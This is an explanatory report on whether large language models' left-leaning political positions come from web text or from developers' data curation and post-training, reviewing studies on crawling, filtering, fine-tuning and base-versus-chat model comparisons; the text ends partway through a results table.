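# Do a language model's political positions come from its developers' data choices or from the web?

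## What the question asks and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It is trained to do this on trillions of tokens of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers who ask them political questions mostly find that their answers lean left of the public in the United States and Europe. The source of this lean is disputed.

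Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her country should adopt a carbon tax. One critic blames the company, whose staff picked the training data, commissioned the example answers and decided who would grade them. Another blames the internet, because the company trained its model on what people had written and, this critic thinks, most people who write about carbon taxes like them. People make both arguments about real models. Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributes the leftward lean of all leading models to "the types of training data available on the internet". Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that experts commenting on the announcement also pointed to training data, particularly the amount of American English in it. A study comparing models from several countries states the opposite view in its title, *Large Language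 Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024).

The question is confusing partly because both critics are complaining about data. The text comes from the web, and the company chooses which of it to use. To separate the two, this report uses "web distribution" to mean the mix of views in web text before a developer selects from it. "Curation" means every decision about which data a model learns from and how to weight or label it, from the first crawl of the web to the last preference label.

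Data selection can tilt the mix of political views in a training set without anyone having politics in mind. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) breaks every selection method into two parts. A utility function $v(x)$ gives each document $x$ a number, such as its resemblance to a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that number to set how many times the document enters the training set, which is 0 or 1 in filtering and can be any whole number in mixing. For example, a filter for good prose might be applied to 50 web pages in favour of a carbon tax and 50 against. If it happens to keep 40% of the pages in favour and 20% of the pages against, the model trains on 20 pages for the tax and 10 against.

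### From the web to a base model

Most large developers do not disclose their datasets. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives Meta zero for identifying the main public datasets behind Llama 4, because Meta named only broad categories such as publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is an exception because it publishes the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each decision in enough detail for a reader to follow a page about the carbon tax through the whole process.

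The page first has to get into a crawl, a stored copy of part of the web. Olmo 3, like many other models, starts from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Baack (2024) interviewed its staff for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* and found that they rank each web domain by its harmonic centrality. This is roughly the sum of $1/d$ over all other domains, where $d$ is the number of links it takes to get from the other domain to this one. Domains that many others link to score high, and a high score gets a domain into the crawl and increases the number of its pages included. A national newspaper will score well, while an obscure local forum may be missing altogether. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive holds the entire web.

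Site owners also influence what a crawl contains, because they can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of the politically neutral ones shut out OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar contrast: among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. So other people shape the mix of views before the developer handles the data, and they keep changing it. The web therefore has no single distribution of views, because the mix depends on the crawl and its date.

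Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024. They then removed 84.6% of the documents using simple rules that target spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English. The language rule excludes a French editorial on the carbon tax, for example, along with most political argument from outside the English-speaking countries.

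The team then deduplicated the documents in three steps. Removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, which differ only in details such as headers and footers, and then repeated passages inside documents left 9.7 billion. If two hundred local papers run the same syndicated column against a carbon tax, the crawl may hold two hundred pages, but the model's developers have one after deduplication. It isn't obvious which count is fairer, because a column that two hundred editors chose to print arguably has a larger presence in public debate than a blog post that nobody copied.

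The quality filter is a classifier that decides which pages are good enough to train on, and it learns from examples of good and bad text that developers choose. Olmo 3's developers took their good examples from four collections. One holds explanations from a Reddit forum, and the other three hold instructions or conversations with chatbots, including real users' chats from a collection called WildChat. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab, built an earlier and widely used dataset called the Pile. According to Baack, its good examples were text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Neither group picked its examples for their politics, but both gave some influence to the people who wrote or upvoted them.

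Then the developers set the source mix, or how much of each kind of text the model will see. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, with a tool that *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many very small models, each on a different blend, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers to benchmark questions. From these results they estimated which blend would do best on average. That blend contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic they repeated the best-scoring pages, up to seven times, and dropped the worst. The share of political writing in Olmo 3's training data is therefore a by-product of test scores in subjects like coding and general knowledge. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix, or one for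 every eighty in the original crawl, though many of those left out were duplicates. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens and academic PDFs nearly 14%.

Pretraining turns this text into a model. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on another 100 billion from more selective data in a "midtraining" phase. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of a large corpus. Given the question about a carbon tax, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions as if the text were a survey form.

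Even a base model may not purely reflect human writing on the web. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 include instruction examples and worked reasoning generated by other organisations' models, including Google's Gemini. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset sampled. Developers had already filtered those datasets, so the finding describes curated text rather than a raw crawl.

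### From a base model to an assistant

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. In the notation of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and SFT minimises

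$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

over the collection of examples. This is next-token prediction again, with answers that someone has picked as the text. Whoever writes the answers decides what the model imitates, and that someone need not work for the developer. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.15 million prompts, some 300,000 of which came from WildChat. Where the existing answers came from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, the Olmo team replaced them with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. If one of those prompts concerned a carbon tax, OpenAI's curation reached the Allen Institute's model by way of the reply.

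After SFT, the model is trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human or AI rater preferred. Many companies pay people to do the rating. These workers follow the company's written instructions, as Baack notes, so their labels reflect both their own judgement and the company's. The Olmo 3 team generated its labels automatically. In many pairs, the preferred answer is the one from Qwen3 32B, a large model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer is from a version about one-fiftieth the size. In others, a GPT model graded several answers, and the team used the worst as the rejected one.

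Developers can use the labels in two main ways. The older one goes through a reward model, which learns from the pairs to give any answer a score $r(x,y)$. Training sets the scores so that

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

is high across the labelled pairs. Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result can stand for the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. The developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. It puts $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ in the place of $r$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ a constant, and so raises the probability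 of preferred answers relative to rejected ones directly. Olmo 3 uses DPO.

In both methods, the label applies to the whole answer. A rater may prefer a reply about the carbon tax because it is clearer, but if that reply also supports the tax, training rewards both the clarity and the support.

Olmo 3 went through one more stage, reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, code and following instructions, but also on general chat, where another language model judged the replies. The team then chose among several candidate versions based on benchmark averages, the length of the answers, and what they call a "vibe test", in which people tried the candidates and judged how they behaved.

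### What counts as a stated position

A stated political position is the side that a model's answers take on a question of policy. Bhatia and colleagues sort each answer into support, neutral or oppose and average over many prompts on a topic. Ceron and colleagues look for consistency in supporting or opposing a policy, and they call this a stance and avoid the word "bias", which suggests something in need of correction. A stance score puts the result on a scale from −1 to +1. For a set of documents, Ceron and colleagues compute it as

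$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number that support the policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. Thirty documents for a carbon tax and ten against give +0.5.

A model's description of itself doesn't count as evidence of its political positions. ChatGPT denies having any when asked directly, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out, but questionnaires keep finding a political lean in its answers.

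Three other things are easy to confuse with a stated position. One is a factual error, such as "no country has ever had a carbon tax", whereas "the country should adopt a carbon tax" is a position. The distinction is less clear for claims about cause and effect, such as "a carbon tax will reduce employment". *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that a user may read such a claim as a summary of the evidence when it partly reflects a prior the model learned in training.

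Meta reports refusals and political lean separately for Llama 4. Refusals on debated topics fell from 7% in its previous model to below 2%, and the rate of answers with a strong political lean fell by half. A developer could reduce the rate of strongly leaning answers just by making its model refuse more questions, so an audit that ignores refusals can mistake a model that often refuses for one that is balanced.

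The last is the effect on users, which is why many people care about stated positions. Ceron and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models shifted people's political beliefs, and an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their vote. But persuasion depends on the reader as well as the text, and a one-sided answer may convince nobody.

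### Two counterfactuals

The two critics of the carbon-tax answer are both making counterfactual claims. Write $s(W,C)$ for the model's stance score, given the available text $W$ and the developer's curation $C$. The critic who blames the internet claims that the score would have been different if the same developer had used different text $W'$, so $s(W',C) \neq s(W,C)$. The critic who blames the company claims that it would have been different if another developer, with curation $C'$, had used the same text, so $s(W,C') \neq s(W,C)$.

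Both claims can be true together. Suppose the model scores +0.4 on the carbon tax, but would have scored 0 if either the text or the developer had been different. Each critic can then explain the whole lean, and there is no good way to divide it into percentages, because it took both causes to produce it. The comparisons are also vague until someone specifies the other text and the other developer. A rival company with the same habits might well have produced the same score, but that would not show that the habits made no difference.

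Researchers hold roughly three views. The first is that models mirror the text of the web. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) says they all draw on "a similar, politically-tilted informational well". The second is that developers' training choices create a model's political positions, above all in post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues this for bias about international conflicts. The third is that the question needs to be split, because the source of a position may differ by training stage and political issue.

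## The case that models mirror the text of the web

People who hold this view point out that chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta give similar answers to political questions, even though the companies are rivals that employ different people and keep most of their methods secret. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored their answers from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight averaged between 19 and 39. If each company were giving its model its own politics, the scores should vary more. The companies do all use text from the web, and *The Hidden Bias* treats that text as the likely cause because differences in architecture and training method had so little effect on the models' political lean.

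Some chatbots from outside the United States also lean left, though a Chinese company and a Californian one probably didn't set out to teach the same politics. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave seven chatbots a dozen standard ideology scales and compared each score with the chatbot's own estimate of how a typical politically active American would answer. Six scored to the left of that estimate, including DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Google's Gemini showed no measurable lean.

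Meta's claim that the lean comes from internet training data is somewhat credible because Meta can see its own data and outsiders can't. But the claim also benefits Meta by clearing the company of blame, and the announcement gives no measurement of the data. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta's sources also include people's conversations with its own chatbot, so not all of the data came from the open web.

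### Why the text would lean left

The similarity argument requires a reason for web text to lean left, and Neuman and colleagues offer one based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mostly on care and fairness. Conservatives value those too, but give more weight than liberals do to the other three. The people who write books, articles and websites are disproportionately urban, Western and college-educated, and they write a great deal about individual rights, inclusion and avoiding harm. Western academic ethics has a similar emphasis. On this account, a model trained on such text has no nation, church or family of its own to be loyal to, so it defaults to what would be best for everyone, which in practice means care and fairness. The lean can therefore arise without any programmer intending it, as an "emergent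 property" of "democratic, rights-focused discourse".

This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. All seven chatbots ranked care first and fairness second when asked to rank the five foundations. The researchers then asked the chatbots to explain their answers, but a chatbot's explanation of itself is a poor guide to how it works. Two of the explanations even conflict, which shows that training data can be used to explain opposite results after the fact. On a scale that measures how far someone defends the existing social order, Gemini scored higher than its estimate for a typical American and attributed this to training text full of patriotic and pro-market narratives. DeepSeek scored lower and attributed this to the many critiques of the system in the training text.

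Besides the web, Neuman and colleagues name human feedback and safety training as causes. When they compared one base model with its chat version, the chat version was further left overall. It also scored higher on a scale of Machiavellianism, although they had expected raw internet text to be more "Machiavellian" than the polished assistant.

### Counting left and right in the training data

The direct way to test the mirror view is to read the training data. Ceron and colleagues did this for three families of open models, which they chose because their pretraining datasets overlap as little as possible: Pythia (trained on the Pile), Falcon 2 (RefinedWeb) and Olmo 3 (Dolma 3, then Dolmino 3 in midtraining). For Olmo 3, they could also get the SFT and preference data.

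Billions of documents are too many to classify this way, so the team drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and used all of the preference data. They used reservoir sampling, which passes through a dataset once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They left out code and mathematics, then dropped anything not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each remaining document left, right or neutral. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, the team used the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

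| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

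The skew is largest in the Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the pretraining datasets. This supports the view that models mirror the web, because developers' selection can't easily explain a skew that is larger where they selected less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the datasets also differ in date and sources, and even these two were filtered to some extent.

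The team checked the classifier's labels against human experts' ratings of news articles. The classifier caught 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled most of those it missed as neutral. On a second test set, drawn from Dolma, it caught 89% of the right-leaning items and 81% of the left-leaning ones. These errors undercount left-leaning text, so the true ratios could be higher than those in the table.

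The opposite error, calling a neutral page political, is harder to assess. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles left or right. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because only 6% of the Dolma 3 sample got either label. But the other 94% is neutral, and with so many neutral pages, an error rate of 1% would produce about one in six of the political labels. The second test set contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to measure how common these errors are or which side they favour. The classifier's instructions could also bias the count. They give "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as its right-leaning counterpart, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

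For this reason, Ceron and colleagues ran a check that relies on human labels. They took 94 of the most-visited American news outlets, classed each as left or right by whether it published more left-leaning or right-leaning articles, and searched for the outlets' web addresses in the three datasets that record them. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3.

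The check's result matches the classifier's, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, counted as left-leaning. A dataset with the same number of articles from every outlet would therefore also come out at 79%. The rule also ignores neutral articles, so an outlet with 90 neutral pieces, six left-leaning and four right-leaning counts as left. The check mostly shows that popular American news sites in 2019 published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. Someone who thinks models mirror the web would count that imbalance as support for their view.

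### From documents to positions

Left-leaning documents can be about many different issues, so the team also measured positions on eight policies. The left tends to support four of them: more environmental protection, a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy and a liberal society (civil rights and protection of minorities). The right tends to support the other four: free-market economics, restrictive public finances, restrictive migration, and law and order. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. Its precision averaged 78% on a test set of 200 documents, but was 69% on law and order. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, particularly about public finances.

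The stance score from the previous section then gives one number per issue. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which makes

$$\frac{839-217}{839+217} \approx +0.59$$

On restrictive migration, the counts were nearly even, at 234 for and 280 against (−0.09). The web text in these datasets leans further left on some issues than on others.

To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They presented each statement in six wordings with each of 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation $r$ between the eight scores for a model and the eight for its data. A value of 1 means that the two sets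 of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

The correlation averaged 0.88 across all pairs of model and dataset. For Olmo 3 it was already 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the base model, before any post-training, and 0.96 between the SFT data and the model trained on them. The Olmo 3 base model's positions leaned the same way as the finished assistant's, and Falcon 2 showed much the same pattern. The four pretraining datasets also correlated with each other, at 0.96 on average. Ceron and colleagues infer that curation mostly keeps a corpus's political direction and changes only the strength of its stance on some issues. This is the best evidence for the mirror view, because it shows that rival datasets contain similar politics and that models have similar politics before anyone trains them to be assistants.

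### What the correlation can't tell

The 0.88 average is less certain than it looks, because five of the seven pairs behind it involve versions of Olmo 3. Using one figure per family (0.93 for Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2, 0.66 for Pythia) lowers the average to 0.82, and Pythia's figure isn't statistically significant because that model gave so many invalid answers. The figures are also imprecise because they rest on only eight issues. The 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46, a moderate relationship, to 0.98, a nearly perfect one.

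The choice of issues also inflates the correlation. Any left-leaning source will tend to score above zero on the four left-wing policies and below zero on the four right-wing ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation between any two such sources. A hypothetical source that scores +1 on every left-wing policy and −1 on every right-wing one correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.91, while Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, correlates with it at 0.88. A high correlation therefore shows that the model and the data both lean left, which the document counts and the audits had already suggested, but adds little evidence that the model's lean came from the data.

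A related problem is that the datasets are too similar to tell apart. If a model $M$ has correlation $r_{MA}$ with dataset $A$, and $A$ has correlation $r_{AB}$ with dataset $B$, then the correlation between $M$ and $B$ has to lie within

$$r_{MA}\,r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, and Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its training data. Falcon 2 must therefore correlate with the Pile at between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though it wasn't trained on the Pile. The Pile would "explain" Falcon 2 about as well as RefinedWeb does. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish that changing the data would change the model.

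A larger set of questions helps with the first of these problems but not the last. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already surveyed at least 1,500 Americans about each case, so the researchers could compare each model with the public as well as with training data. They searched five public corpora for documents on each case. In Dolma, for example, they found 206 documents on a case about lethal injection. They then had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones on a sample of 80 documents, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

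Two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their own training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched the corpora significantly more closely than they matched public opinion. This counts against the idea that models pick up the views of the population at large, but it doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3 70B correlated with the training corpus RedPajama at 0.53 and with Democratic respondents at 0.48, and the difference could be due to chance. An older model called T0 correlated significantly only with the general public, and the multilingual BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora the researchers tested it against.

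The datasets were again hard to tell apart. Six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, whether or not they had trained on them. The six include GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Xu and colleagues plausibly take the pattern as a sign that the corpora share a political lean. The pattern also means that the method can't show which corpus a model was trained on.

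Other researchers also find a left lean in web text, but not on the same issues. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, a widely used web corpus, and found strong progressive leanings on subjects like gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. Among the RefinedWeb documents that Ceron and colleagues classified, about three opposed free-market policy for every one that supported it. Both corpora are mostly English web text, so the difference may come from how each team chose its topics and labelled documents. Until someone explains it, anyone who claims that models mirror the web's views on economics needs to say which measurement of the web they are using.

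If models mirror the web, they don't do it simply by repeating whatever appears most often. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how many documents in public corpora mention a news outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets. This test is crude because a document can use the phrase to praise or attack an outlet, and because the corpora were stand-ins for training data that the developers haven't published.

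### An experiment that changed the text

To get beyond correlation, researchers have to change the training text and see how the model changes. The best example concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for government-coordinated news. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with such news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that other sites had copied the wording, so a developer couldn't remove it just by blocking official sources.

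The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then got the same kind of English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

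In the notation of the previous section, this compares $s(W',C)$ with $s(W,C)$, changing the text while keeping the rest of the recipe the same. The scores differ, so text alone can move a model's stated position. The comparison with unscripted articles on the same events shows that the slant of the text matters as well as its subject.

Commercial chatbots show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The same company made the model for both languages, so its politics can't easily explain the difference, though its post-training may work less well in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries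 whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's language tended to favour its government more, relative to answers in English. They report that the findings on commercial models held when they repeated the tests with newer models.

The experiment shows that models can absorb a slant from text that no AI developer wrote, but not that this is how English-language chatbots came to hold left-leaning positions such as support for a carbon tax. The final stretch of the experiment's pretraining used only scripted articles, whereas in ordinary training such articles are scattered through a much larger mix. Waight and colleagues also expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a great deal of text with consistent wording, in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. English is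 neither scarce in the training data nor spoken mainly in one country.

### Where the likeness breaks down

The argument rests on the similarity between different developers' models, which has exceptions. The eighth model in *PoliticsBench* was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It averaged −7.81, slightly to the right, although its answers varied so much between scenarios that the average isn't distinguishable from zero. xAI has the same web to draw on as other developers. Llama 4 also complicates Meta's own theory that models mirror the web, because the company halved the model's rate of strongly slanted answers, to one "comparable to Grok". Meta changed the pretraining mix and the post-training methods at the same time, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

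Models from different countries also differ in their political positions. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared answers in English and Chinese. They found that on American governance and foreign policy, a model's origin predicts its slant better than the language of the question does, while on China-related issues the language matters more. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* also finds regional differences, but it notes that a developer's region affects the choice of training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers. A Russian model may differ from an American one because it was trained on more Russian text, which would be consistent with the view that models mirror the web.

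Even where models agree, shared web text is only one possible reason. Developers also copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs, as the Olmo team did with answers from GPT-4.1. If several companies reward the same polite, inclusive style of answer, their models will converge regardless of what the web contains.

The post-training data are the hardest to reconcile with the view that models mirror the web. The SFT data for Olmo 3 contain more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in Dolma 3. On five of the eight issues, their stance is significantly stronger than that of the pretraining datasets combined. Some of this may be an artefact of labelling. The common topics in these data have keywords like "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", so the classifier may be counting polite refusals of offensive requests as left-wing.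 But a developer selected these example answers, so the raw web can't be directly responsible for their proportions.

Ceron and colleagues reply, in effect, that post-training came too late to matter much, because the correlation between data and model rose only from 0.91 in the base model to 0.96 in the SFT version. A correlation can't support that conclusion, since it depends on the pattern of scores across issues and not on their size. If a model moved from +0.2 to +0.6 on every left-wing policy and from −0.2 to −0.6 on every right-wing one, its correlation with its data would stay the same.

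## The case that developers' training choices create the position

Developers make a chatbot by training a base model further, so the two versions share all of their pretraining text. If the base model's answers sit near the political centre and the chatbot's lean left, the shared text can't explain the difference on its own, and the extra training must have contributed. This is the main argument that developers create a model's political positions. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of what the developer did after pretraining, which comparing different companies' chatbots can't do because they differ in many other ways.

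### From the centre to the left

Rozado (2024) made an early comparison of chat and base models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. He gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Nearly all the tests placed most of the models left of centre, and only the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to +10 on each axis, the chat models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre on the same tests.

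The base models Rozado tested scored near the political center on average, but so did a hypothetical model that picked its answers at random, which he included for reference. On average, 42% of a base model's replies weren't valid answers, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the allowed answers, and for the base models its matches agreed with his own only 56% of the time. He called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

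Rozado also showed that a small amount of data can shift a chat model's politics. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens from left-leaning magazines, books and generated answers, and another on 6.8 million tokens from right-leaning equivalents. Each model shifted in the direction he intended. A developer could therefore set a model's politics after pretraining, though the result doesn't show that any developer has done so.

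Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to put the measurement on a firmer footing. They combined the Political Compass statements with items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 different ways. Their measure is

$$\frac{(A_R-D_R)-(A_L-D_L)}{2}$$

where $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ are the same for left-wing ones. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a model that agrees with everything scores 0.

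The base versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral all scored near the centre, and the chat versions scored further left. But the base models' scores were much less certain and depended on the prompt's wording. The base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond", so its overall score near the centre is an average of very different results. GPT-4, which OpenAI had put through extensive post-training, also scored close to the centre, so post-training doesn't have to leave a model on the left.

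The size of the shift is easier to judge in comparison with real voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents, and applies the same weights to the models' answers. Scores run from roughly −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), and people who call themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in the 2022 survey.

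In tests of base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the Falcon and Qwen base models scored within about a point of voters who favour neither party. The Llama base model scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. All three chat versions scored around −2.75. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 survey's questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively.

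These base-model results are more reliable than Rozado's because the researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and the three base models usually gave the same answer both times. The team dropped a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the lean. Only "amplified" fits Llama on the 2022 questions, because the base model's score was already more than half as far from zero as the post-trained model's.

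"Amplified" also fits what Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found when they asked models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In a simulated election with 100 votes per model, the chat versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 72B cast every vote for Biden. The base versions gave him 85, 47 and 100. The researchers then asked about the two men's policies on 45 topics and scored the answers with a word list that counts pleasant and unpleasant words. The gap in Biden's favour was larger after post-training for all three kinds of question:

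| What the question asked for | Gap, base models | Gap, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's policies | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Their positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Their negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already showed about 70% of the chat models' gap on the neutral question. Some of that gap may not be a political lean, because any description of deportations will contain unpleasant words. This problem affects both versions of a model, so it casts more doubt on the base models' lean than on the increase from base to chat model.

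The comparisons all show that post-training moves models to the left, but they give different starting points. The correlation Ceron and colleagues found between base models and their training data doesn't resolve this difference, because a base model with a very faint left-wing pattern can match its data closely and still score near the centre on a voter survey.

### Countries instead of parties

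The boldest claim for the developers' role concerns international conflicts. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One model came from each of two American developers (Meta and Google), one French developer (Mistral) and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

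The test consists of short stories about a dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says the pilot made a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent ran the stories with all 28 pairings of eight countries.

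A model might choose option A because it is listed first, or because the model always sides with the defender, without favouring either country. Bladon and Bent therefore wrote each type of dispute in two versions, with the first country as the aggressor in one and the defender in the other. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to one question and its opponent in answer to the other. They kept the 31 of 79 stories in which the preference reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

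They scored the model on its probabilities for the two answers before it wrote anything:

$$\log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{the other country})$$

A score of zero means the model gives both countries the same probability, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China. The Chinese developers' models scored as follows in English.

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
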